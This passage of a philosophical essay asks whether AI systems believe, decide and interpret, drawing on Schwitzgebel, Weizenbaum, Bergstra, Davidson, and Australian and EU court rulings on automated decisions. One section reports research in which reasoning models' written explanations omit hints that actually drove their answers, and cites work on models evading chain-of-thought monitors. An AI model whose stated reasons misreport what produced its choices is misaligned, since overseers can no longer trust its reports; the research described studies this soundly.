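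Their replies work best against arguments from single failures. We can learn something about tokens from the "strawberry" mistake because researchers could explain it independently of the model's ability to count. If a model's statements conflicted with its actions throughout and nobody had such an explanation, it would be less convincing to say that the model had the beliefs all along but didn't show them. Their default also needs a qualification. We have no particular reason to suspect that the appearance of a mind is misleading in a stranger who writes letters, but we know that training selected for that appearance in a language model. This doesn't show that the model has no mind, but it makes a fluent sentence weaker evidence of one than it would be from a stranger. Consistent behaviour across unusual tasks is better evidence, since imitating individual sentences would not obviously produce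 it.

### Belief as a surface pattern

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks belief requires nothing deeper than such a pattern. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever the brain is like inside. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think a little less of a friend's taste when she buys a pair. These dispositions hold only under normal conditions, so someone can keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings and still have the belief.

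Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine people who are built differently inside but have all the dispositions that believers have, and to suppose we say they "schmelieve" things instead of believing them. We would soon want a word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, because we care about what people will do, feel and infer, and seldom about how they are built inside. We would use that word wherever we now use "believe". Schwitzgebel suspects that it is what we meant by "believe" all along. If so, a machine's working differently from a brain is no reason to say that the word has changed its meaning.

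But his list of dispositions includes conscious experiences, such as the feeling of revulsion, so a machine without any experiences would be at best an in-between case of a believer. To avoid settling whether machines are conscious, he introduces the term "belief*" for the pattern without the experiences. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence.

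Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 generally did not meet these conditions. That March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then correctly listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He found no belief* about manganese in such a reply, but allowed that models came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. The results of Smolin and Wilder suggest that more capable models have since become steadier, at least in the kinds of judgment they tested. Schwitzgebel's method of assigning belief* topic by topic still seems right, since a model can have a stable pattern about Paris and none about manganese.

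He expects robots to make such talk unavoidable. For example, a robot that assists a nurse leaves the pills in the second drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the second drawer, finds it empty, says that the pills are supposed to be there, asks whether somebody has moved them, and starts to search. It was wrong, it responds to evidence, and its search makes sense given its task. The robot is much like the creature that looks in its other pocket when the coin is missing, except that it can also say what it expected to find. Anyone who has to work with the robot will say that it thought the pills were in the drawer.

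Schwitzgebel thinks that people will then drop the asterisk, and that "believe" will come to mean what "believe*" means now. He therefore accepts part of the change-of-subject objection, but only because he counts conscious experience among the connections of belief. For someone who doesn't, the robot already has what "believes" has always required, so the word can apply to it without changing its meaning.

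### What would the believer be?

When someone says that a chatbot believes something, it is less clear which thing they are talking about than when the nurse says that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, observes that a user sees one name and one column of text, but behind these there may be a network, stored memories, search tools and several separate calls to the model. He suggests that the unity may belong mainly to the interface. He is writing about consciousness, but belief raises the same difficulty, because the supposed beliefs differ depending on which of these things is taken to be the believer.

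The network is one candidate. It contains information from training, such as the capital of France, and the same network is used in thousands of conversations at once. But it is passive, and nothing a user shows it in an ordinary conversation changes it. If an assistant reads a notice that a bridge has closed and reroutes a lorry, the network has not learnt about the closure. Another user who asks about the bridge at that moment may get the old answer from the same network.

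It seems better to attribute this belief to the single conversation, meaning the network together with the text it is working on and any tools it can use. To measure how far conversations with the same network can diverge, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from another line of reasoning usually helped to predict a model's choices, but answers from the same line generally predicted them better. So separate conversations share a good deal, but they can also reach different conclusions from the same facts.

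The third candidate is the character that the system plays. A system asked to play a medieval physician may say that bad air causes the plague, and will explain bacteria if asked to stop pretending. It would be odd to say that the conversation believed in bad air and then changed its mind. According to Khadangi, the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street defend the view that such characters have minds of their own, while others treat the character as distinct from the process that produces it. The physician looks more like a part in a play than a mind. The assistant's usual character is harder to dismiss, because the system may have no other role to return to.

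This gives the objection another way to defend its second premise. The network keeps what it has learnt but does nothing by itself. The character makes assertions, but they may not be sincere. If each connection of belief belonged to a different thing, no single thing would have enough of them together, even if every experiment succeeded. The best answer is that the running system has several of them together. In one conversation, an assistant can read the notice, tell the driver about it and change the route, using both what the network learnt in training and what the notice added. Such a believer may last only a few minutes, which is strange, but a person who died a minute after reading the notice would still have believed that the bridge was closed.

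## What deciding involves, and whether machines do it

A driver who believes that the bridge is closed still has to decide whether to take the long road or go home. Decisions draw on beliefs, but someone can have all the relevant beliefs and still be undecided, so the word "decide" is connected to other concepts in ways that "believe" is not.

Suppose a hospital in Leeds offers a job to Ruth, a nurse in Cardiff, and wants an answer by Friday. She thinks she could either take it or turn it down. The pay is better, but her mother is ill and lives in Cardiff. On Thursday Ruth decides to turn the job down. She stops wondering whether to go, stops looking at flats in Leeds and drafts a letter declining the offer. Until she posts it she can change her mind, and she would have a reason to if her mother said she was moving to Leeds. If Ruth's husband asks why she refused, he expects an answer, and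 he may resent it if her mother's illness was only an excuse.

The example contains five connections. Ruth regards the alternatives as open, weighs reasons for and against them, settles the question by forming an intention, can reconsider, and is answerable for the result.

The alternatives only have to seem open to the person deciding. If the hospital had secretly withdrawn its offer on Wednesday, Ruth would still have decided on Thursday to refuse it. In 1690 the philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The man can't leave, but if he doesn't know the door is locked, he can still decide to stay. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems are agents, partly because they behave deterministically, apart from random parameters that developers build in. But if scientists discovered that Ruth's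 brain was deterministic too, hardly anyone would say she had never decided about the job, though some philosophers would conclude that she wasn't free.

Weighing reasons may take almost no time. A man who jumps into a canal after a child hasn't compared much, though he can say afterwards what his reason was. Forming an intention is more essential to deciding. Ruth might want to stay in Cardiff and predict that she will, knowing what she is like about her mother, without yet having decided to. Once she has formed the intention, she plans around it and doesn't need to reconsider her reasons unless something new comes up.

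### Calculating, classifying, choosing and causing

Causing an outcome, even an important one, is not enough to count as deciding. A frost can ruin a harvest without deciding anything.

A payroll clerk who works out a pension is calculating. The sum has one right answer, which isn't up to him. A packer who weighs an egg and puts it in the box marked "large" is classifying. She finds out which size the egg is, and has to decide something only if the box is full. Choosing is closer to deciding, and people often use the words interchangeably, but a shopper who takes one of twenty identical tins of soup chooses a tin without having to settle any question.

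Nobody disputes that the bank's lending program calculates a probability of 0.31, classifies the applicant as a bad risk and triggers a refusal letter. The employee who told the applicant that the program "decided to refuse" either used "decided" to mean these three steps together or meant something more.

### Selecting the option with the highest expected value

Decision theorists and computer scientists use the word for roughly these three things. In their thin sense, a decision problem consists of a set of options, the possible outcomes of each option, a probability for each outcome, and a number for how good or bad each outcome is. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. To decide is to select the option with the highest expected value.

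Suppose the bank gains 1,000 if a borrower repays and loses 10,000 if he defaults. Refusing the loan brings in nothing and costs nothing. If the risk of default is 8 per cent, the expected value of lending is

0.92 × 1,000 − 0.08 × 10,000 = 920 − 800 = +120,

so the bank should lend. At a risk of 10 per cent, it is

0.90 × 1,000 − 0.10 × 10,000 = 900 − 1,000 = −100,

so it should refuse. In general, if p is the probability of default, lending is worth 1,000 − 11,000p on average. This is zero when p is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. No single loan ever brings in 120, but a thousand loans at 8 per cent would bring in about 120,000 altogether, because some 920 borrowers would repay and 80 would not. The bank's limit of 25 per cent would make sense for a different kind of loan, on which a default costs only three times what a repaid loan earns.

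A programmer can write the whole rule in one line: refuse if p is above 1/11, and otherwise lend. Programmers call such a line a decision too, but they mean only that the next step depends on a condition.

This notion is exact and useful, and it applies to Ruth as well, if she is willing to put numbers on her pay and her mother's health. But it leaves out most of the connections. It requires only that one option rank highest and that the system select it, not that anybody took the other option to be open, could have reconsidered, or has to answer for the result.

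### What the rule leaves out

If the lending program only applies this rule, the managers who wrote the rule had already made most of the decisions. They decided that a default costs 10,000, that the applicant's own hardship has no weight, and that the only options are to lend or refuse. If a guarantor would cover half the loss, lending at a 10 per cent risk of default would be worth 900 − 500 = +400, and both the bank and the applicant would be better off than after a refusal. A loan officer might think of asking for a guarantor, but the program never compares that option with the others because nobody listed it.

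The program contains an instruction for lending and one for refusing, but nothing in it represents a refused loan as one it could have granted. Once the letter has gone out, no intention remains to guide what the program does next. If the applicant sends in a corrected payslip, the program runs again with the new figure, as a pair of scales gives a new reading when someone adds a weight. This is hard to call reconsidering, because the program keeps nothing from the earlier run to revise.

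Much of this also seems to be true of a clerk, Tom, who reads the risk off a screen, looks it up in a table and stamps the file. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes derivative decisions from original ones, which take independent and often creative thought. Tom's decision would be derivative. The governing body of a sport makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them. Alrawashdeh's other example is a nurse in an emergency department who follows the hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, where she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were at fault, Alrawashdeh argues, the people who wrote them are responsible.

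But a referee has to judge whether there was a foul, and Tom only has to read a number. He can still decide whether to follow the table. He may notice that a payslip is missing and telephone the applicant, or he may refuse to stamp the file because he thinks the rule is unjust. If he never considers doing either, it is natural to say that the bank decided and Tom processed the paperwork. Clerks say this about themselves ("It's not my decision, I just apply the rules"). We are therefore not being unfair to machines if we don't say that a program applying the same table decides.

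Some officials have even less discretion than Tom. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that the Australian government made mandatory in aged care in November 2025. Human assessors collect data about an old person, and the tool sets the level of funding. In many cases, the tool lowered the support of people who had asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse, and the assessors could not override it. The department received 834 requests for internal review. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong but can't change it has not decided it, even though she is a living human being with beliefs and reasons.

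The employee's sentence about the lending program is therefore true in the thin sense of "decided" but false in the sense we use for Ruth. The applicant will probably understand it in the second sense. He would learn more, including whom to complain to, if the employee said, "The bank decided to refuse anyone above the limit, and the program worked out that you were above it."

### Weizenbaum and Bergstra on dividing the vocabulary

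Two computer scientists have tried to prevent this confusion by using one word for machines and another for people. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, used "deciding" to mean a kind of computation that programmers can in principle get a machine to do. He reserved "choosing" for people. In his sense, choosing takes judgment, which can compare things that have no common measure, such as Ruth's pay and her mother's illness.

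According to Rehak, Weizenbaum became a fierce critic of treating computers as people after he saw users credit ELIZA with empathy and a personality. In his book, Weizenbaum recalls that John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought a computer might reach a correct verdict, but on grounds that no human being should accept, and that people ought not to give it the task.

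Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, uses the words almost the other way round, so that software agents choose without deciding. He defines a decision as the act of someone who occupies a specified role, has explicit intentions, and explicitly expects the decision to help achieve them. The act produces a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract, which leads others to carry out the decision. He uses the term "action determination" for settling what to do next, which all agents do constantly. For example, a driver who sees a traffic light turn red has to determine whether to stop, and how sharply. This is usually not a decision, because there is no time to produce a document first. A buyer who signs for a second-hand car does take a decision. Bergstra also holds that animals never take decisions and that large groups of people hardly ever do.

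He admits that these positions need a "sufficiently exotic" definition. Bergstra (2018), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, asks readers to forget their intuitions about the word. He also warns that we can't infer that there was a coffee-making decision from the fact that somebody made coffee, which is useful to remember whatever definition we adopt. Similarly, the bank's employee can't infer from the refusal letter that something decided to refuse this applicant.

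Weizenbaum would say that the lending program decides but does not choose, and Bergstra would say the reverse. They don't contradict each other, because each gives the words a technical sense and both would describe the program's operation in much the same way. But they also draw the distinction on different grounds. Weizenbaum's depends on whether the result came from calculation or judgment. Bergstra's depends on the agent's intentions and role, so it puts a quick human judgment at a traffic light in the same category as a machine's calculation.

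Bergstra's terms are safer for talking to the public. "Action determination" is ugly, but nobody who hears that a program determined an action will expect it to have reconsidered. Weizenbaum still said that machines "decide", a word with the associations he wanted to deny them. Mays had objected to the same associations in 1952, in response to Turing's writing about machines making decisions. However, Bergstra's definition is much too narrow to match the ordinary meaning of "decide", because it excludes a driver's decision to brake, which most people would accept as one.

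### Two courts on the meaning of "decision"

Judges cannot always settle by stipulation what counts as a decision, because a person's money may depend on whether there was one. This happened in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 821,000 dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men, then entered information into a computer system that produced letters from templates. He did not read the letter before it went out. It said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived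 only a small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already decided in December 2014 to waive nearly all of the interest and could not decide again. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter supported him. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. So there had been no decision, and Pintarich lost.

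As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority took their test from an earlier judgment by Justice Finn, which they found persuasive. In that case a tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether he had done enough to make the result final. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, accepted Finn's words as a description of what deciding usually involves, but not as a test for every case. He wrote that the description "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems to decide in bulk. He cited a 2011 Australian law under which a computer program's decision about business names can count as the agency's own. In 2012, Bergstra still found it hard to imagine software acting in a role with authority unless it impersonated a person.

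Kerr proposed to ask instead whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the outward act to be a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed, since he was doing his job and had the authority to waive the interest. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. Kerr thought that letting officials disown what they had issued by pointing to what they had been thinking would upset basic principles of administrative law.

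The judges disagreed about whether a letter was a decision when it made it look as though an official had made up his mind and he had not. Nobody in the case claimed that the computer had decided anything. The majority's test has an awkward consequence for automation. If a decision needs a mental process and no official ever considers the file, it seems that nobody has decided, however much the letter changes the recipient's life. The majority avoided saying so in general, because they allowed that their description of a decision might not fit every issue. Kerr dropped the requirement of a mental process but kept answerability, which was his main reason for calling the letter a decision. Promises work in the same way. A man who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised, because otherwise nobody could rely on promises.

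The European case concerns a number like the bank's 0.31. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a bad score for her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score, and the company outlined its methods but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A German court asked whether the score was such a decision.

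In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The General Data Protection Regulation does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly because of the regulation's purpose. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the lender could not explain them because it generally doesn't know how they are produced. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

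In ordinary English, SCHUFA calculated a number and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union used "decision" in a technical sense, "within the meaning of" Article 22, and made no finding about what computers can do. It also didn't say that the software decided, since the duties fall on the company. In this legal sense, there could be a decision about the woman without anyone having a mental process about her. The court considered how much the number affected her and who could be made to explain it.

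### Legislation since the rulings

If the majority in *Pintarich* were right, a government that wants computers to make decisions would need parliament's permission to do without the mental process. Australian drafting practice now fits this. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority.

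One example is a 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. iTnews reports that it allowed computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", a term the government's explanatory memorandum applied to exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the automation more modestly, as the use of computers for some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, told a Senate committee that the bill would let the scheme's chief executive automate many types of decision. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS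 for Future Generations) Act* (2026) shows that the bill is now law.

The people who drafted that definition probably wanted the system's output to have the same legal effect as an official's being satisfied that a person needs support, much as lawyers treat a company as a person. They were presumably not relying on any finding that computers have states of mind. But the old words stay in use, and an applicant who learns that the agency was "satisfied" may picture an official reading her file.

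Other Australian measures focus on who has to explain and who can intervene, rather than on what the word means. An amendment to the disability bill requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that from 10 December 2026 companies will have to disclose in their privacy policies what types of decisions their computer programs make. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would establish a mandatory framework for government agencies, including a power for humans to override the computer. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is developing its own safeguards and is unlikely to support her bill.

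### Agents that list options and give reasons

*Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020) argues that computation can never make a decision. The lending program is an easy case for this view, and current AI agents are a harder one. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to Glasgow by noon for less than £80. The agent searches the timetable and lists three trains. It rejects one as too expensive and another as too late, buys a ticket for the third and enters the departure in her calendar. An hour later the railway cancels that train. The agent finds the notice, reviews the alternatives and books a coach.

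This is much closer to Ruth than to the lending program. The agent found the options itself and treated each as something it could buy. It compared them by reasons that fit the aim, and the calendar entry guided its later steps until new information made it reconsider. Rehak objects that AI systems get their intentions from outside. But a travel clerk with no wish to be in Glasgow also gets his intentions from outside, and he still decides which train to book. The clerk does have other aims, such as keeping his job, and nobody has shown that the agent has any of its own. That difference is real, but it concerns why the clerk accepts the task more than how he chooses a train.

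The comparison depends on whether the reasons the agent writes down are the ones that lead it to choose one train over another. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the change. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer.

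In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined a model's internal computation and found a similar gap. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Other experiments suggest that written reasoning matters more when the task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning that a model needs to reach it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave models hints that took several steps to work out. The models could not use these hints without writing out the steps,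 and the text then almost always showed that they had used them. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's estimates vary with the reasoning that precedes them also indicates that the text affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that the text does so through the reasons it states.

People fail such tests too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained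 why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

We still say that these people chose, even though they were wrong about their reasons, so the hint experiments can't show on their own that models never decide. But the stockings were identical, so the shoppers had nothing to decide between. When someone is deciding whether to move to Leeds, we expect their reasons to make a difference, and a friend could test Ruth's by asking whether she would go if her mother recovered. We can test the agent in the same way. If it says that it rejected a train because of the price, it should buy that ticket when the price falls to £60 and everything else stays the same. An agent that passes such tests across many kinds of task is selecting for the reasons it gives. If an agent's selections follow the order of the list instead, whatever it writes about prices, it is only producing text about a decision.

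Ruth and the agent also differ in how long their stated reasons can bind them. Ruth committed herself when she told her husband that she stayed because of her mother, and he may remind her of it when the next offer comes. An agent's stated reasons can bind it within a single task, as long as they remain in the text it works from, but they don't bind it in a later conversation that starts without that text.

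### Whether deciding requires responsibility

Rehak says that agency implies responsibility, among other things, and warns that talk of machines deciding diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. The warning is sound, as the case of the applicant at the bank shows, but it doesn't follow that only something responsible can decide.

People often say that someone has decided something without holding them responsible as they would an adult. A five-year-old with one coin may stand for ten minutes between the carousel and the ice-cream van before she settles which to spend it on. If she then cries because the money is gone, nobody thinks she must bear the consequences as an adult would. A dog that hears its owner at the front door while its dinner is in the kitchen may hesitate in the hall, then run to the door. Bergstra would deny that the dog decides, because it produces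 no piece of information that records its intentions, but that requirement belongs to his technical sense of the word. Many people would say without irony that the dog decided to greet its owner first, and would find it absurd to blame it for leaving its dinner.

Alrawashdeh agrees that animals and children are not moral agents, because they don't grasp moral reasons. She argues that computers never will be either, unless somebody builds one that is conscious and can feel pleasure and pain. She concludes that computers should not make original decisions, since there would be nobody to resent or forgive when such a decision did harm. This argument about what we should let computers do would be pointless if they couldn't decide anything. She herself writes of "decisions made by computers", though she considers them fundamentally different in nature from ours.

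A defender of the objection can reply that the child is learning to be responsible. Her parents ask her why she spent the coin, which teaches her to have reasons and stand by them. This is true, but it doesn't cover the dog, which will never answer for what it does. The reply also suggests that answerability has two parts. The first is being able to give one's reasons, listen to criticism and decide differently next time. The second is being a fit target for blame and having to make good the damage. The child has some of the first part well before she has much of the second. The same may be true, within a task, of an agent that can explain why it bought a ticket and exchange it when the traveller objects.

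If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, the traveller will want a refund from the company that runs it. Similarly, when a child breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour goes to the parents, even if the child decided to throw the stone.

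## Interpreting, and being interpreted

The woman who wanted to reach Glasgow by noon for less than £80 didn't say whether the £80 had to cover the journey home. An agent that spends £75 on a single ticket has taken her to mean only the journey there, and one could say that it interpreted her request. People also say that machines interpret when they do far less. "Interpret" has at least four uses, which differ in what counts as a mistake and in who can argue about it.

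### Executing, classifying, reading and understanding

A Python interpreter is a program that executes another program line by line. If it gives 20 as the value of 2 + 3 * 4, it is wrong, because Python's definition puts multiplication first. The interpreter offers no reasons for its result, but the engineers who maintain it do, and they argue with one another about what the definition requires. Programmers have long used "interpreter" in this technical sense, and nobody infers that the program understands what it executes.

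An electrocardiograph records the heart's electrical activity, and many also print a diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation", above the trace. Doctors call this a computer interpretation. The machine has classified a signal, and the classification is wrong if the patient's rhythm is normal. Its makers can justify trusting it by reporting how often it has been right. A cardiologist can dispute the diagnosis by pointing to something in the trace, but the machine cannot respond to her objection.

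Reading a text is different. A tenant whose lease forbids animals buys a goldfish. The landlord says that a goldfish is an animal, and the tenant says that the clause is there to prevent noise and damage. It would be plainly wrong to read the clause as forbidding house plants, but no measurement can show which of these two readings is right. The landlord and the tenant have to give reasons, and the landlord can't win just by saying what he had in mind. If they can't agree, a judge chooses between their readings and gives reasons too.

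People also interpret one another. A German visitor tells her English host that she will arrive at "half eight". To an English speaker this means 8.30, but the German phrase *halb acht* means 7.30. The host knows this and has dinner ready by 7.30. He has worked out what she believes about English as well as what she means. He can justify his guess by mentioning the German phrase, but if he is wrong she can correct him, and her word about what she meant normally counts for more than his.

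People who say that a language model interprets something usually mean that it reads a text or understands a speaker. Someone who raises the change-of-subject objection will reply that the model only executes and classifies, and that calling this interpretation hides the difference.

### Signposts

*Speaking of Language* (2026) describes legal interpretation as working out the meaning of a rule expressed in natural language. Wittgenstein argued that grasping a rule can't always be a matter of interpreting it. In §198 of the *Investigations* he asks how a rule can show me what to do, since whatever I do agrees with it on some interpretation. A walker who comes to a signpost pointing left might wonder whether to go the way the arrow's tail points. We could hand him a card that says "Follow the tip", but he might misread that too, and then misread a second card explaining the first. Wittgenstein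 says that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Actual walkers just turn left. They have learnt to react to signposts like this, and there is a custom of using them.

He concludes in §201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what we call following the rule or breaking it. He suggests reserving the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

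A machine that only maps text to text can do that. If we ask it to put the clause about animals in plainer words, it gives us another expression of the rule, so it interprets in Wittgenstein's narrow sense. We can still doubt whether it has the kind of understanding that makes further cards unnecessary, but this doubt is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint.

Such a machine can't turn left at a signpost. It can only produce another card until someone connects it to wheels. But we follow some rules by writing something down. A pupil who has to keep adding 2 shows that he understands by writing 1,002 after 1,000. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who writes 1,004 instead and thinks he is going on in the same way. A machine that continues with 1,002 has done what we call following the rule. If it also finds the slip in somebody else's series and accepts corrections to its own, it takes some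 part in the custom. So its lack of a body doesn't exclude it from following rules of this kind.

### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson asked how a hearer could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or translator. He called this radical interpretation, a term that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to a 1973 article. His interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis took up the same problem but also let his interpreter use facts about what goes on inside the speaker.

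Suppose a traveller meets a man whose language nobody has translated. A hare runs across a field in daylight and the man says "sula". He says it again for the next hare, but not for a fox. The traveller takes "sula" to mean that there is a hare. At dusk a cat slips through the grass, and the man says "sula". Either the word covers cats too, or he thinks the cat is a hare. She can't work out what he means or what he believes without already knowing the other. So she assumes that he is mostly right about things he can see clearly. She then takes the meaning from the daylight cases, and his remark at dusk looks like a mistake. If he says something else when the cat comes closer, that supports her view. She also has to find his beliefs largely consistent by her own standards, which Davidson requires of anyone who has beliefs at all.

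In "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", two essays of 1990 that appear in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he applied this to machines. The interrogator in Turing's game sees only text. If the answers are grammatical and apt, she can conclude that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world lies behind them. But that somebody may be the programmer, who may have known how the words were connected with things and given the machine only rules that connect words with other words. Since the interrogator can't see what the machine's words are connected with, she can't tell what it means by them, or whether it means anything. Davidson didn't object to judging the machine from outside, but he thought Turing's interrogator saw too little to do so.

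Davidson would therefore let her watch the machine deal with things that she can see too. Even then, somebody might simply have programmed a machine with a camera to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog appears. When a person says it, we can assume that he learnt the word by encountering dogs. To show why this matters, Davidson borrows an argument from Putnam, in which a man has learnt the word "dog" entirely from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When he meets his first dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog, even though he is disposed to use it exactly as we do. Davidson thinks that if a machine has never experienced dogs, we have no reason to suppose it means anything by the word.

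Davidson doesn't think it matters what the machine is made of or how it began. Silicon would do, and so would "reconstituted orange juice" if it worked in the same way. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy seems to recognise his friends and speak English, but he denies that it has thoughts, because it has not learnt anything from dealings with the world.

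The cogs show that a speaker's history can affect what his word means, but not that a word without such a history means nothing. If the swamp copy asks for coffee, complains that the coffee is cold and adds milk, it is hard to believe that "coffee" is only a noise to it. Davidson is more convincing when he says that we have to watch a machine for longer than a person, because a brief look lets us infer a person's history but not a machine's.

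### Cameras, tools and long conversations

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a dog. Its use of "dog" is connected to dogs through people who encountered them and wrote about them, much as our use of "dodo" is connected to dodos. Davidson allows such indirect connections only where there are direct ones in the basic cases. A text-only model has no direct connections, unless we count texts among the things it has dealt with.

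A model that has also learnt from photographs is better placed to have beliefs about dogs. Dogs caused the patterns in the pictures, and those patterns shaped the model's responses, so nobody had to program it to say "That's a dog". Still, people took the photographs and chose the captions, and the model never did anything a dog could respond to.

Davidson asked for an interaction between a speaker, an interpreter and a world they share, and tools bring a system closer to this. The agent that repairs a program changes a file and receives an error message because of the change. The user can open the same file and tell the agent that it has misread a line. The agent and the user therefore interact in a shared world, although it contains little except files and tests. Such an agent therefore has a better claim to mean something by "the test failed" than by "the dog barked".

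Long interactions add some history, but in most assistants the network doesn't change during use, and information from earlier sessions is available only when stored text is put back into the system's input. A man with severe amnesia may depend on a notebook in a similar way, and his words still mean something. But he learnt them before his illness, from the things and people around him.

Davidson thought it made most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree. By his standards, an agent with a camera and tools is closer to thinking than the computers he knew in 1990, but it interacts with the world in far fewer ways than a child does. He also required a thinking machine to resemble a person physically in important ways, because an interpreter has to see what the machine is responding to. That requirement seems too strict for an agent that works on files, since an interpreter can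 see this from a log of what the agent opened and changed.

### Things that others can interpret

We can interpret a diary, but it doesn't interpret anything itself, and the same may be true of a computer. In Davidson's example, we learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays. He says that the information is represented in the computer, but that we can't interpret the computer as having it, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week.

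Davidson and Dennett agree that a thing has beliefs only if an interpreter could make sense of it as largely rational, but they ask for different evidence. Dennett is satisfied if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, so a chess program qualifies within chess. Davidson thinks it is only a metaphor to say that computers play chess, because a player has to want to win, and that requires some idea of winning at other things and other desires that might compete with this one. They also disagree about the swamp copy. We could predict its behaviour as well as Davidson's own, so it meets Dennett's condition from the first minute.

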